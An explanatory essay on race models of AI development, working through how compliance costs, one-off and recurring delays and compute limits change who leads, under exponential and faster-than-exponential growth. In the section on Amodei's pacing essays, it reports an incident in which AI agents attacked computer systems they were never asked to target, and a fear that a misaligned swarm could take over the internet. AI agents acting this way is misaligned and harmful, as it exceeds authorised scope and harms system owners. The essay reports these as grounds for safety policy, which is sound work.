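# Regulatory friction and exponential AI progress in models of a development race

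## What a race model is and what counts as regulatory friction

A race model is a simplified mathematical description of companies or countries competing to build more capable AI. Economists and forecasters use such models to work out what happens when a government slows some or all of the competitors. Regulatory friction is any cost, wait or limit that a rule places on developing or releasing AI, such as a bill for safety tests, a month's wait for an inspector, or a cap on the computers a company may use for research. People disagree sharply about how much friction matters when the technology improves exponentially.

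The essayist Scott Alexander argues in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that the effect of safety rules on the American lead is "too small to matter", and is unsure whether they would shrink or extend it. Alexander puts the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models for dangerous behaviour, at $5 million and $15 million, and allows $25 million for a large company doing the same work itself. That is at most 0.1% of the cost of training a model such as GPT-6, which Alexander puts at $25 billion or more. People inside AI labs told Alexander that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total of 1% of training costs. The United States has roughly ten times China's compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train, study and run AI models. The 1% share would fall if training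 budgets kept multiplying and testing costs did not.

The rival claim is that friction can make a country lose the race. Announcing a Senate hearing in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote Cruz alongside industry lobbyists who made the same case against state AI laws, and reject their argument. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply to Scott Alexander on the blog Strange Loop Canon, makes a more careful version of the claim. It accepts much of Alexander's arithmetic but objects that friction slows iteration, and that the speed of iteration matters most once AI systems help to build their successors.

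In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) gives three conditions that must hold for a country to gain by dropping its rules. The rules must slow developers appreciably, the speed regained by dropping them must produce a lasting lead, and arriving first without safeguards must make the country more secure. Abiri denies all three, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, since a gap in test scores does not measure how many months separate two developers. But the conditions are useful because a model can represent each one.

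### The parts of a race model

The players in a race model may be two firms, three laboratories or two countries. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, use two profit-seeking firms and think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, each firm chooses a development speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed), and its capability is the running total of its past speeds.

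A race model also includes a reward for being ahead. In many models, this is a prize for the first player to reach some milestone, such as AI that outperforms human experts. Arbel and Tokson object that AI competition has no finish line and that a lead brings only a temporary advantage, but a race model can do without a finish line. Fudenberg and Koh, for example, give firm 1 a continuous flow of profit, exp(αA₁ − βA₂), where A₁ and A₂ are the two firms' capabilities and α is larger than β. Firm 1's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's for as long as the game lasts.

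The game ends when a disaster strikes everyone. Modellers describe the risk with a hazard, the chance per month of catastrophe given that it has not yet happened. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to a chance of about 11% over a year and 30% over three years. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard depends on how far the leading firm's capability exceeds a safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and rises at a fixed pace. A firm that pauses above the threshold is therefore still in danger until the threshold catches up.

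A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If capability starts at C₀ and has a doubling time of d months, then after t months it is C₀ × 2^(t/d). METR measures the length of software task that an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the number of hours a human professional would need. According to Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, that length doubled every seven months until the middle of 2024 and every four months afterwards. If the length starts at one hour and doubles every four months, it reaches 8 hours after one year and 64 after two. If it doubles every seven months, it reaches a little over 3 hours after one year and about 11 after two.

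A claim that "capability compounds" means little until its author states the units. METR's tasks are mostly well-specified programming problems, and by July 2026 the best models had reached the top of its scale. Wiblin also reports the Epoch Capabilities Index, which blends some 40 benchmarks. On that index, progress looks like a straight line from 2022 to 2024 and a line two to three times as steep since then. Neither picture is wrong. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, capability also rises in a straight line when a firm races, and the exponential growth is in profits.

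Followers also learn from leaders. Diffusion is the progress a follower gets from the leader's ideas and models instead of from its own research. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept quiet about its methods, yet the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own version, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson use this case to argue that a leader who speeds up often pulls its rivals along. They concede that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, where the advantage lies in factories and tacit skill. With strong diffusion, a rule that binds only the leader slows the follower too. The AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier*, makes this point about American rules and China: Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or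 steal. (The AI Futures Project is a research group that builds forecasts and scenarios of AI development.)

The last part of a race model is the equilibrium, a set of choices in which each player is doing the best it can given what the others do. Suppose two labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each can race or hold back. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Racing gives each lab a higher payoff whatever its rival does, so in equilibrium both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

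If there is a 40% chance of a disaster that wipes out both labs' earnings whenever either one races, a lab that races alone can expect 2.4. That is less than the 3 it earns under mutual restraint, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium too, because a lab whose rival races can expect 1.2 from racing and 0.6 from holding back. With these payoffs, the threshold for mutual restraint to be an equilibrium is a 25% chance of disaster. Below that, a lab that expects its rival to hold back will still race, and only something from outside, such as an enforceable rule, can keep both restrained. Above it, the labs might both hold back without outside help, provided each believes the other will.

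### Five forms of friction

"Regulation" covers rules that enter these equations in quite different places.

- A fixed cost stays the same in absolute size while the developer's budget and capability grow. Alexander's $25 million for testing is one.
- A one-off delay is a wait that happens once and moves the whole growth path later. The AI Futures Project's simplest option, a temporary pause on improving frontier models, would work this way if nothing else changed during the pause.
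- A recurring delay is a wait that every development cycle repeats. An inspection before each new model may be used is the plain case; another is the same group's idea of letting companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- A limit on research compute leaves a company its computers but restricts what it may do with them. Under one of the group's proposals, 70% would go to serving outside customers and 25% to published safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable.
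- A cap on risk sets a ceiling on the hazard itself, for instance 1% a month for each company. The developer may meet it by slowing down, or by building the system more safely at the same speed.

Much of the disagreement between Alexander and the critics comes from conflating these kinds of friction, and both sides could be right about the kind they have in mind. The $25 million is a fixed cost. The 1% figure also includes delay, which lab staff added in, but a percentage of training cost can't show whether that delay happens once or recurs with every model. Slower iteration, the worry in the Strange Loop Canon reply, is a recurring delay or a limit on research.

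A race model may also be unable to represent some kinds of friction. Fudenberg and Koh assume that development has no direct cost, so someone would have to add compliance costs to their model, though it can already represent a limit on development speed. Anyone who cites a race model for or against a law should check that the model includes the law's main burden.

### When, who and how risky

A rule can change when a milestone arrives, who reaches it first, and how risky the arrival is. These come apart easily. Suppose the leader is on course to reach a milestone in 24 months and the follower in 26. A three-month delay for both moves the dates to 27 and 29 and leaves the order alone. The same delay for the leader only puts the follower first, at 26 months, although the world sees the milestone just two months later than it otherwise would. A one-month delay for the leader preserves the order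 and halves the lead. Whether a small delay "loses the race" thus depends on how it compares with the lead, and a growth rate alone cannot settle that. (All of this ignores diffusion, which would hold the follower back as well.)

Risk does not follow automatically from the timing of development or the order of arrival. At a hazard of 1% a month, 24 months of development carry a 21% chance of catastrophe, and 36 months carry a 30% chance. The slower path is safer only if the monthly hazard falls below about 0.67%, because safety research makes good progress in the extra time or because developers take fewer chances. The order of arrival can also affect risk if one developer is more careful than another. A rule might change the risk while barely changing the timing, for example by giving inspectors enough access to detect a model's bad behavior before its developer relies on it.

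### Why the question became practical in 2026

For some years, calls to slow AI came mainly from outside the industry. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), calling for tools to pace AI development (Willison, 2026). Pacing means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than is possible. The signatories, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and several founders of Anthropic, warned that automated AI research might push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing. Willison counted 1,324 names by 2 August, and Fudenberg and Koh later cited 1,386.

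The signatories asked for the means to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown, which was a narrower request than some coverage implied. OpenAI's own statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, placed the need "at some point in the future". The letter is relevant to race models because it says competitive pressure stops each company, and each country, from slowing down alone. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma in the headline of *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

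Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and one of the signatories, went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should begin slowing capability gains now. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had advanced drastically faster since roughly that summer, mostly because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. He saw fast growth as a "warning sign", as CBS News reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026), whereas the first camp treats it as a reason not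 to worry about friction.

In 2023, Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026 models were useful to study, and he thought an extra year or two before critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. In terms of the arithmetic above, he was betting that the monthly hazard would fall by more than enough to offset the added months.

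The plan had three steps. In the first, Anthropic committed by itself to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law hindered this. The third would extend coordination to authoritarian governments as far as possible. The plan did not call for stopping development, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still called a halt infeasible and undesirable, even as he proposed legislation that included speed limits on AI improving itself.

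Fudenberg and Koh note critics' warnings that government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms, and Amodei runs one of them. The September essay also claims that developers could coordinate their pacing without losing their commercial advantage and without the United States losing its lead, which researchers can examine directly with race models. The claim is plausible for rivalry among American firms if a common rule, one that binds every developer in the race, slows them all equally. Whether it holds for the lead over China depends on how long that lead is, how much of China's progress comes from American models, and whether the third step ever happens.

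## Fixed costs, delays and slower growth in an exponential race

The simplest model that can test the two claims about friction has two developers, each of whose capability doubles every six months. They learn nothing from each other, neither reacts to what the other does, and the leader is ahead only because it started earlier. This is an illustration, and six months is not an estimate of real progress. It does sit between the four-month and seven-month doubling times for METR's task lengths, and the economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses the same figure for the growth of compute. (In Gan's model research speeds up more slowly than compute grows, because four times the compute only doubles the speed.)

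Write A for capability and t for time in months. If capability grows in proportion to its size, then

dA/dt = gA, which gives A(t) = A₀e^(gt).

A six-month doubling time means g = ln 2 / 6, or about 0.1155 a month. Starting from A₀ = 1, capability reaches 4 after one year, 16 after two and 64 after three.

This equation describes smooth progress, but labs improve their systems in rounds. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that if every round takes the same time and raises capability by the same proportion, overall growth is exponential. The curve here would fit a lab that finishes a new model every four months, each 59% more capable than the last.

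Because the question is who arrives first, it helps to measure every form of friction by how many months it delays the leader.

### A bill that stays the same size

Suppose a rule costs the leader a fixed sum every month, initially equal to 1% of its spending, and that spending grows in step with capability. The sum falls to 0.25% of spending after one year and 0.06% after two, and the share keeps falling towards zero.

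If research slows by the same percentage as the rule takes from the budget, and that share starts at s, the growth rate at time t is g(1 − s·e^(−gt)). This assumption is pessimistic, since in Gan's model a 1% cut in research compute slows research by only about half a percent. Adding up the shortfall over the whole future gives a total delay of s/g months, which for s = 0.01 is 0.087 months, or a little over two and a half days. The $25 million testing bill in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, at 0.1% of the cost of a training run, would delay the leader by about six hours.

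This result holds only if the budget keeps growing while compliance costs stay fixed. If those costs rise with the size of the models, as they would if bigger systems needed more testing, they keep taking 1% of the budget and growth is permanently 1% slower. Every milestone then takes about 1% longer to reach, which adds a week to a two-year race. That delay is still small, but it would double to two weeks over four years, whereas a fixed cost never delays a milestone by more than two and a half days.

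A fixed cost also burdens smaller developers more. A sum that is 0.1% of the leader's budget is 10% of the budget of a company a hundredth the size, and on the same assumption it delays that company by 26 days. This could matter a good deal to the structure of the industry, but it has almost no effect on a race between the largest developers.

### A fixed drag on capability

A rule might instead take away a fixed amount of progress each month, c, whatever the developer's capability. The equation becomes

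dA/dt = gA − c.

There is one level of capability, c/g, at which growth and drag exactly cancel. Let X be the distance above that level, so that X = A − c/g. Then dX/dt = gX. X therefore grows exponentially, just as A did before, and

A(t) = c/g + (A₀ − c/g)e^(gt).

As time passes the first term becomes negligible beside the second. What remains is the original curve multiplied by 1 − c/(gA₀). Multiplying an exponential curve by a constant has the same effect as sliding it along the time axis, so the drag ends up as a delay of fixed length:

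D = −ln(1 − c/(gA₀)) / g.

With A₀ = 1, a drag of 0.01 a month delays capability by about 0.8 months in the long run. A drag of 0.05 delays it by 4.9 months, 0.10 by about 17, and 0.11 by 26. At 0.1155 capability stays at its starting level, and above that it shrinks.

A drag is therefore small only if it is small relative to gA₀, the developer's monthly progress when the rule arrived. A drag of 0.10 a month is only a tenth of a starting capability of 1, but it removes 87% of the first month's growth. After a year, the developer reaches 1.4 instead of 4.

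Timing matters just as much. If the same drag of 0.10 starts a year later, when capability is already 4, the delay is 2.1 months. If it starts after two years, the delay is about two weeks. Under exponential growth, a fixed burden that arrives late therefore causes little delay, but one that arrives early could cause a long one.

Whether a burden is "fixed" also depends on the scale used to measure progress, because progress that is exponential on one scale can be a straight line on another, as Ord notes of chess ratings.

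If a rule removes 0.01 a month from the logarithm of capability rather than from capability itself, the growth rate falls from 0.1155 to 0.1055 and stays there. Progress that would have taken two years takes 2.3 months longer, and progress that would have taken four years takes 4.5 months longer. The delay has no upper limit. This is a guess, but several hours of paperwork in every researcher's week seems closer to this kind of burden, since it takes a share of whatever progress the researchers would have made.

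### One wait, or a wait in every cycle

If the leader stops completely for d months and then resumes the same path, its capability at time t is A(t − d), the level it would otherwise have had d months earlier, and it reaches every later milestone d months late. An identical developer that never stopped stays ahead by a constant ratio, e^(gd). That ratio is 1.12 for a one-month stop, a 12% lead in capability, and 2 for a six-month stop.

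The absolute gap between the twins keeps widening, though. With a one-month stop, it is 0.4 after one year, 1.7 after two and 7 after three. A critic of the rule could plot this gap as an alarming curve, while a defender could plot the lag in months as a flat line. Both plots would be accurate, but only the lag affects who arrives first.

Growth economists would call this a level effect, a one-time change in the height of the curve. A growth effect changes the curve's slope for a long time. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use this distinction in asking whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times faster. They conclude that regulation may delay AI's economic impact but is unlikely to block the acceleration. They also find that taking a few more years to build up the stock of AI workers reduces predicted growth only slightly. These conclusions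 concern the world economy over decades, so a leader who is only a few months ahead can take little reassurance from them.

A delay that recurs in every cycle lowers the growth rate. The lab that finishes a model every four months gains 59% each time. If a one-month inspection is added in series, so that all research stops until it ends, each cycle lasts five months and still brings a 59% gain. Ord gives the doubling time as the length of the cycle divided by the number of doublings it contains. A 59% gain is two-thirds of a doubling, so the doubling time rises from 6 months to 7.5. The growth rate falls by 20%, from 0.1155 to 0.0924 a month, and the time to any milestone rises by 25%.

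If a wait of w months is added to each cycle of T months, growth falls to T/(T + w) of its old rate, and progress from any level to a higher one takes 1 + w/T times as long. The slowdown depends on the length of the wait relative to the cycle. A one-week wait in a four-month cycle slows growth by about 5%, while a one-month wait in a one-month cycle halves it. Ord suggests that governments might require frontier labs to report their cycle lengths, which he calls generation times. Without those figures, an outsider can't tell whether a proposed inspection would slow growth slightly or seriously.

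Labs would presumably adapt by making fewer, larger improvements. If a lab could make one large improvement every eight months instead of two smaller ones, it would face half as many inspections, and a one-month wait would slow its growth by 11% instead of 20%. A wait attached to each model would therefore encourage bigger jumps between models, which would reduce safety. Ord warns that such jumps deprive society of the chance to learn from systems of intermediate power.

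Recurring delays also arise without regulation. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes investors who prefer to expand compute in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and check the returns before continuing. The time from planning a model to deploying it is also getting longer. As a hypothetical example, if each tenfold step took 24 months instead of 18, compute would grow 25% more slowly.

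Some models combine a recurring cost with slower progress. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes a race in which a developer who follows safety procedures pays a cost in every round and also takes longer over each one. In the paper's main examples, unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast, so a safe developer needs 50% more time to finish. The payment reduces the safe developer's earnings but not its speed, so a rule that costs little can still cause a long delay.

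### Delaying release and delaying research

The analysis of recurring delays assumed that research stops during each wait. Many proposed rules would instead require a wait before a model's public release. If the lab's own researchers are allowed to use the new model and start on its successor in the meantime, the wait does not directly slow research. Customers get each model a month late, but the lag stays at one month however many models are inspected, so the recurring wait affects the public like a one-off delay.

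Between a full stop and a release delay lies a rule that lets research continue but bars researchers from using the newest model. Ord describes an equation for feedback of this kind, in which today's progress depends on capability some time ago. If the tools are one month old, it reads

dA/dt at time t = gA(t − 1).

If growth has a steady rate r, then r = g·e^(−r), which gives r = 0.104. Growth is 10% slower, half the loss from a full stop. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals sets an age limit of nine months for tools. With tools that old, r would be 0.065, making growth 44% slower. Both figures assume that AI does all the work of improving AI. While humans still do much of that work, old tools slow growth less.

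Abiri mentions that Chinese regulators delayed the release of Baidu's chatbot ERNIE-Bot by roughly six months to complete a mandatory security assessment. At the growth rate used here, a rival that faced no such wait would have had a product twice as capable by the time ERNIE-Bot launched. Baidu may also have lost six months of research, depending on what its engineers could do while they waited.

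Even if a release delay doesn't slow research directly, the company earns revenue and hears from users later. Suppose a lab pays for all its research out of current sales, and its sales grow as fast as its capability. A one-month release delay lowers its revenue at any given date by 11%. With Gan's assumption about compute, that would initially slow research by about 6%. The 6% figure is likely an overestimate for labs that can borrow or raise money from investors.

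A gap between a lab's internal and released models also affects its rivals. In an extension of their model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's internal progress becomes visible, and starts to earn profits and create risk, only after a fixed lag. A longer lag lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking a mutual slowdown more tempting. With a six-month lag and a six-month doubling time, a lab's internal models could be twice as capable as its public ones. A mandatory wait before release could therefore make voluntary restraint harder, unless someone outside the lab can see the internal models.

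### When the follower arrives first

The raw lead, L, is the number of months since the leader was where the follower is now. If the leader would reach the milestone in t months without the rule, the follower would reach it in t + L months. The follower wins only if the leader's total delay by the time it reaches the milestone exceeds L. This condition holds for any shape of growth, provided the rule doesn't change the follower's own path.

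With a six-month lead, a fixed drag changes the winner of a long race only if it removes more than half of the leader's initial growth, or about 0.058 a month here. The threshold is one half because a six-month lead is exactly one doubling.

A recurring delay needs a little more work, since it accumulates. Let the leader start at 1 and grow 20% more slowly than the follower, which starts at 0.5. Their capabilities are

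leader: e^(0.8gt)  follower: 0.5e^(gt).

The leader and the follower are level after 30 months, when both stand at 16. At full speed, the leader would have reached 16 in 24 months, so the rule changes the order of arrival only if the finish is more than 24 months away at full speed. If it is 12 months away, the leader arrives after 15 months and the follower after 18. If it is 36 months away, the leader arrives after 45 months and the follower after 42.

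More generally, a leader whose growth is slower by a fraction q loses a lead of L months after L/q months. The follower reaches the milestone first only if the milestone was more than L(1 − q)/q months away for the leader at full speed. Gan proves a related result for a leader moving at a steady speed. If the follower's own research makes it faster than the leader, it eventually overtakes, unless the leader finishes before then.

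The table gives the leader's delay for two distances to the finish, each measured as the time needed at full speed. A leader with a six-month lead stays ahead after any delay shorter than six months.

| Friction on the leader | Delay in months, finish 24 months away | Delay in months, finish 48 months away |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed bill, 1% of spending at the start | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bill that stays at 1% of spending | 0.2 | 0.5 |
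| Fixed drag of 0.01 a month | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Fixed drag of 0.10 a month | 16.9 | 17.3 |
| One-month stop, once | 1 | 1 |
| One-month wait before release only | 0 | 0 |
| Research with month-old models | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| One-month stop in every four-month cycle | 6 | 12 |

When a delay recurs, the winner depends on how far away the milestone is, which nobody knows. If the milestone were equally likely to lie at any distance up to 48 months, a developer with a six-month lead would lose the race half the time under a 20% slowdown.

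### Can friction be too small to matter?

Alexander's claim that the effect of safety rules is too small to matter holds up well for their financial costs. Even if spending 1% of training costs on compliance permanently slowed progress by a full 1%, a six-month lead would take 50 years to disappear.

The argument is weak where it infers lost speed from cost. A 1% loss of speed corresponds to a stop of about 1.2 days in each four-month cycle. A three-week review might cost a lab very little in fees and staff, but if research stopped for those three weeks each cycle, growth would fall by about 15%, and a six-month lead would last a little over three years. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* is therefore right to treat the speed of iteration separately from cost. But its objection applies only to the extent that a rule interrupts research, and testing that runs alongside the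 next round of work need not do so.

Abiri reports, and disputes, an industry argument that when capabilities double every six months, a review lasting months or years guarantees obsolescence. At that rate, a six-month wait before release would keep a company's products at half the capability of an unregulated rival's. That might be ruinous commercially, but the ratio would not keep falling unless the wait also held up research. If the lab had to stop for six months after every four months of work, its growth rate would fall by 60% and it would lose a six-month lead in ten months.

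When delays recur, the speed of AI progress does not affect the order of arrival, although both camps appeal to it. The overtaking time, L/q, does not depend on the growth rate, g. If two races have the same lead in months and the same percentage slowdown, the follower overtakes at the same date whether capability doubles every three months or every three years. Faster growth does make a fixed cost fade sooner, and it makes each month of lag a larger difference in capability. But fast growth alone does not establish that friction is harmless or that it is fatal.

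### What the model leaves out

The models leave out some effects that could make friction less harmful. A follower that learns from the leader slows down when the leader does, which makes overtaking harder. Gan assumes that installed compute keeps growing while a lab pauses, so the lab resumes with more compute and a one-month pause sets it back by less than a month. Rules may also save time. Abiri cites an IBM report that new standards for recording the origin of data cut the company's clearance time for outside data by 58%.

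Other omissions work in the opposite direction. The model holds the cycle at four months. If AI speeds up its own development and cycles get shorter, an inspection of fixed length takes up a growing share of each one. The model also leaves out the possibility that a lab loses customers, staff or investors because of a delay.

If a rule applies to both developers and slows their growth by 20%, the leader still arrives first, and its lead grows from six months to 7.5. The follower is still one doubling behind, and each doubling now takes longer.

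Ord expects growth to level off eventually, as AI approaches a limit set by hardware, data or the nature of intelligence. Near such a limit, a late developer may have much the same capability as an early one, and the value of the lead would depend on what the leader did while ahead.

The model's largest omission is the possibility of catastrophe. Without it, slowing down has no benefit, and every rule only harms the developer that obeys it.

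## Growth faster than exponential and the time each round of research takes

Exponential growth assumes that when capability doubles, the pace of progress doubles too. If AI does much of the research that improves AI, a doubling of capability might more than double the pace. The usual way to write this down, as Ord explains, is to raise capability to a power:

dA/dt = kA^r.

The constant k sets the overall speed, and the exponent r measures how strongly the pace responds to capability. At r = 0, capability rises in a straight line. At r = ½, it rises with the square of time, which is faster than a straight line but slower than an exponential. At r = 1, growth is exponential. Above r = 1, growth is hyperbolic: each doubling takes less time than the one before, and capability in the model becomes infinite on a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

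*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) gives the time until the singularity as A₀^(1−r) / (k(r − 1)). Suppose r = 2 and capability starts at 1, growing at first by 0.1155 a month, the rate that would double it every six months under exponential growth. The singularity is then 8.7 months away, and the first three doublings take 4.3, 2.2 and 1.1 months.

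Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. Modellers assume that some limit takes over before the hyperbolic curve reaches infinity. But if the limit is very high, a lab might follow the curve through many doublings first, and during that time the curve would predict its progress better than an exponential would.

### What a month is worth near a singularity

Suppose one lab pauses for a month and an identical lab does not. Under exponential growth with a six-month doubling time, the lab that kept going stays 12% ahead. With r = 2, its capability is 1/(ks) when s months remain before its singularity, and the paused lab's is 1/(k(s + 1)). The ratio of the first to the second is 1 + 1/s, which is about 1.2 six months before the singularity, 2 one month before, and 5 a week before.

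The lag stays at one month, so in a race to a milestone the leader still loses only if its delay exceeds its lead. But if victory depends on the gap in capability between the two sides at a given time, a month could decide the outcome near the singularity even though it made little difference half a year earlier. Ord lists the widening of this gap among the dangers of self-improving AI because it makes a winner-take-all race more likely.

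A permanent slowdown, by contrast, can do less damage than it would under exponential growth, because the race ends sooner. As an illustration, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, use an exponent of 1.39 and an initial doubling time of about 4.5 months, which puts the singularity 16.7 months away. If a rule made the leader's growth 20% slower at every level of capability, the leader would get there in 20.8 months, still ahead of an unregulated follower that started six months behind and would need 22.7 months. Under exponential growth, the same slowdown would erase a six-month lead after 30 months.

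Li and colleagues also model improvements that arrive at random times. If each one adds 1% to capability, the singularity arrives in 15.5 to 17.9 months in 90% of cases. If each one doubles capability, the range is 9.7 to 31.9 months. Delaying one of two identical labs by a month would usually decide the race between them if progress came in many small steps, but luck would matter far more if it came in a few large ones.

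### Why a singularity needs ever shorter rounds

Ord argues that singularities are harder to produce than the power equation suggests. The argument starts by replacing kA^r with any function of capability, f(A). Gaining a small amount dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to reach infinity is

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity.

If this total is finite, there is a singularity. When f(A) is a power of A, every exponent above 1 produces one. Other functions can give growth faster than exponential without a singularity. One example is f(A) = A log A, which rises faster than A, so capability eventually overtakes every exponential. But the integral is log(log A), which has no upper limit, so capability never becomes infinite in a finite time. It might go from 10 to 100, then to 10,000 and then to 100 million in equal stretches of time.

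Ord suggests how such growth might arise. If there are A AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log A because they learn a little from one another, then progress is proportional to A log A. This is a narrow case, as Ord concedes, and growth could easily fall outside it if ideas get harder to find.

Ord's next step makes this kind of growth much more likely. Labs improve AI in rounds, and a new model can help with research only once it is finished. If the length of a round, called the generation time, cannot fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite however large the gains. For example, if every round adds A², growth is far faster than exponential but has no singularity, although the same formula in continuous time would produce one.

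A singularity requires infinitely many rounds of research in a finite time. Ord proves that it occurs if and only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains in capability add up to infinity. The total time can be infinite even if each round is shorter than the last, as when rounds take 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, the total is two years.

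Faster improvement within rounds cannot make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. A lab that multiplies its capability by 2^A in every round never reaches a singularity if its nth round lasts 1/n years. But a lab that adds only 1/n to its capability in its nth round does reach one if that round lasts 1/n^1.01 years.

Li and colleagues get the same result with a different equation, in which new AI systems start to contribute to research only after a fixed delay. Any delay, however short, removes the singularity, but growth remains extremely fast. With a three-month delay and their illustrative values, the logarithm of capability doubles about every 6.4 months in the long run.

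Ord considers it very unlikely that labs can bring generation times close to zero. An AI system can redesign the software around a fixed model in seconds, but better training methods take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The quickest loops improve only a small part of the whole system. Ord therefore describes a plausible path with four phases:

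- exponential growth at the speed of human research;
- faster than exponential growth while rounds get shorter;
- exponential growth again, at machine speed, once they stop getting shorter;
- a plateau.

Rapid progress could be a concern even without a singularity. If AI made research ten times faster, a decade of progress would arrive every year without a change in the shape of the curve. An observer also couldn't easily tell which phase of growth had begun. For example, monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% is faster than exponential, but that pattern would not produce a singularity if it continued.

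### A fixed wait in shrinking rounds

Ord mentions enforced pauses as a possible restriction on AI that improves itself, but does not work out how they would affect growth. One can infer from the generation-time result that a mandatory wait in every round would limit growth more as rounds get shorter.

Suppose a lab's rounds of research last 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, and each doubles its capability. Ten rounds take 12 months, or 22 if a regulator requires a one-month pause in every round. The pause lengthens the first round by only a sixth. But the research takes 11 days by the fifth round and less than nine hours by the tenth, while the pause still lasts a month. Infinitely many rounds would fit into the first year without the pause, but the pause eventually slows growth to about one doubling a month.

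The wait also uses up a lead sooner when rounds get shorter. A leader that obeys the rule loses one month per round to a follower that does not, so a six-month lead lasts six rounds. If every round contains four months of research, the sixth ends after 30 months. In the example with shrinking rounds, it ends just before month 18. Shorter rounds increase the percentage by which the wait slows the leader, but faster AI progress does not by itself make a given percentage slowdown more dangerous.

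By contrast, if spending doubles with capability, a fixed monthly bill that starts at 1% of spending delays the lab by only about two and a half days in total, as it does under steady exponential growth. If the lab instead pays a fixed charge for each new model, the charge stays at 1% of each round's spending, because rounds shorten as quickly as spending grows. Ten rounds then take less than four days longer in total. But if the lab's budget stays flat while its software improves, a fixed charge per model would act like a wait of nearly two days in every round.

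The conclusion about waits depends on how a regulator designs the rule. If inspectors used AI to speed up their work, so that the wait was always a sixth of the research time, ten rounds would take 14 months and growth would still reach a singularity. A rule that applied only to newly trained models would not cover improvements to the software around them. A wait that lets research continue with the newest model does not lengthen the round.

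### Does compute change the regime or only the speed?

A rule that slows growth only postpones the singularity unless it also changes the growth regime, which would remove the singularity. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use elasticities to work out when AI progress would keep accelerating even if compute and the number of human researchers stopped growing. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another.

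Better algorithms affect the discovery of further algorithms in two ways. They directly make new discoveries easier or harder, and they also make AI more capable, which lets it do more of the research. Progress accelerates by itself when

direct effect + (effect of algorithms on AI capability × effect of AI capability on discovery) > 1,

where each effect is an elasticity. The sum on the left plays the part of r in the power equation.

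Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the condition holds if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15%. They compare this threshold with the gain between two Anthropic models 16 points apart, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic engineers reported in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points, that is 9% per point, which is below the threshold even using a fourfold figure that Cunningham and colleagues think is too high.

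But 9% is an average over the period, and the researchers believe the effect is growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The evidence therefore suggests that the loop was too weak to sustain acceleration over the whole period, but it is less informative about late 2026.

The amount of compute does not appear in this condition. If the elasticities stay the same, changing the amount of compute makes progress faster or slower but does not change the regime. Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways compute could matter more. A shortage of computers for experiments could weaken the effect of AI capability on discovery. Compute might also be part of the feedback, if better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. That adds terms to the sum, so progress could accelerate even when the software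 loop alone is too weak. A limit on the growth of compute would remove those terms. Cunningham and colleagues warn that, as long as progress depends on adding compute, even small obstacles to releasing models would reduce the revenue that pays for it. Release delays could therefore weaken the loop without directly restricting research.

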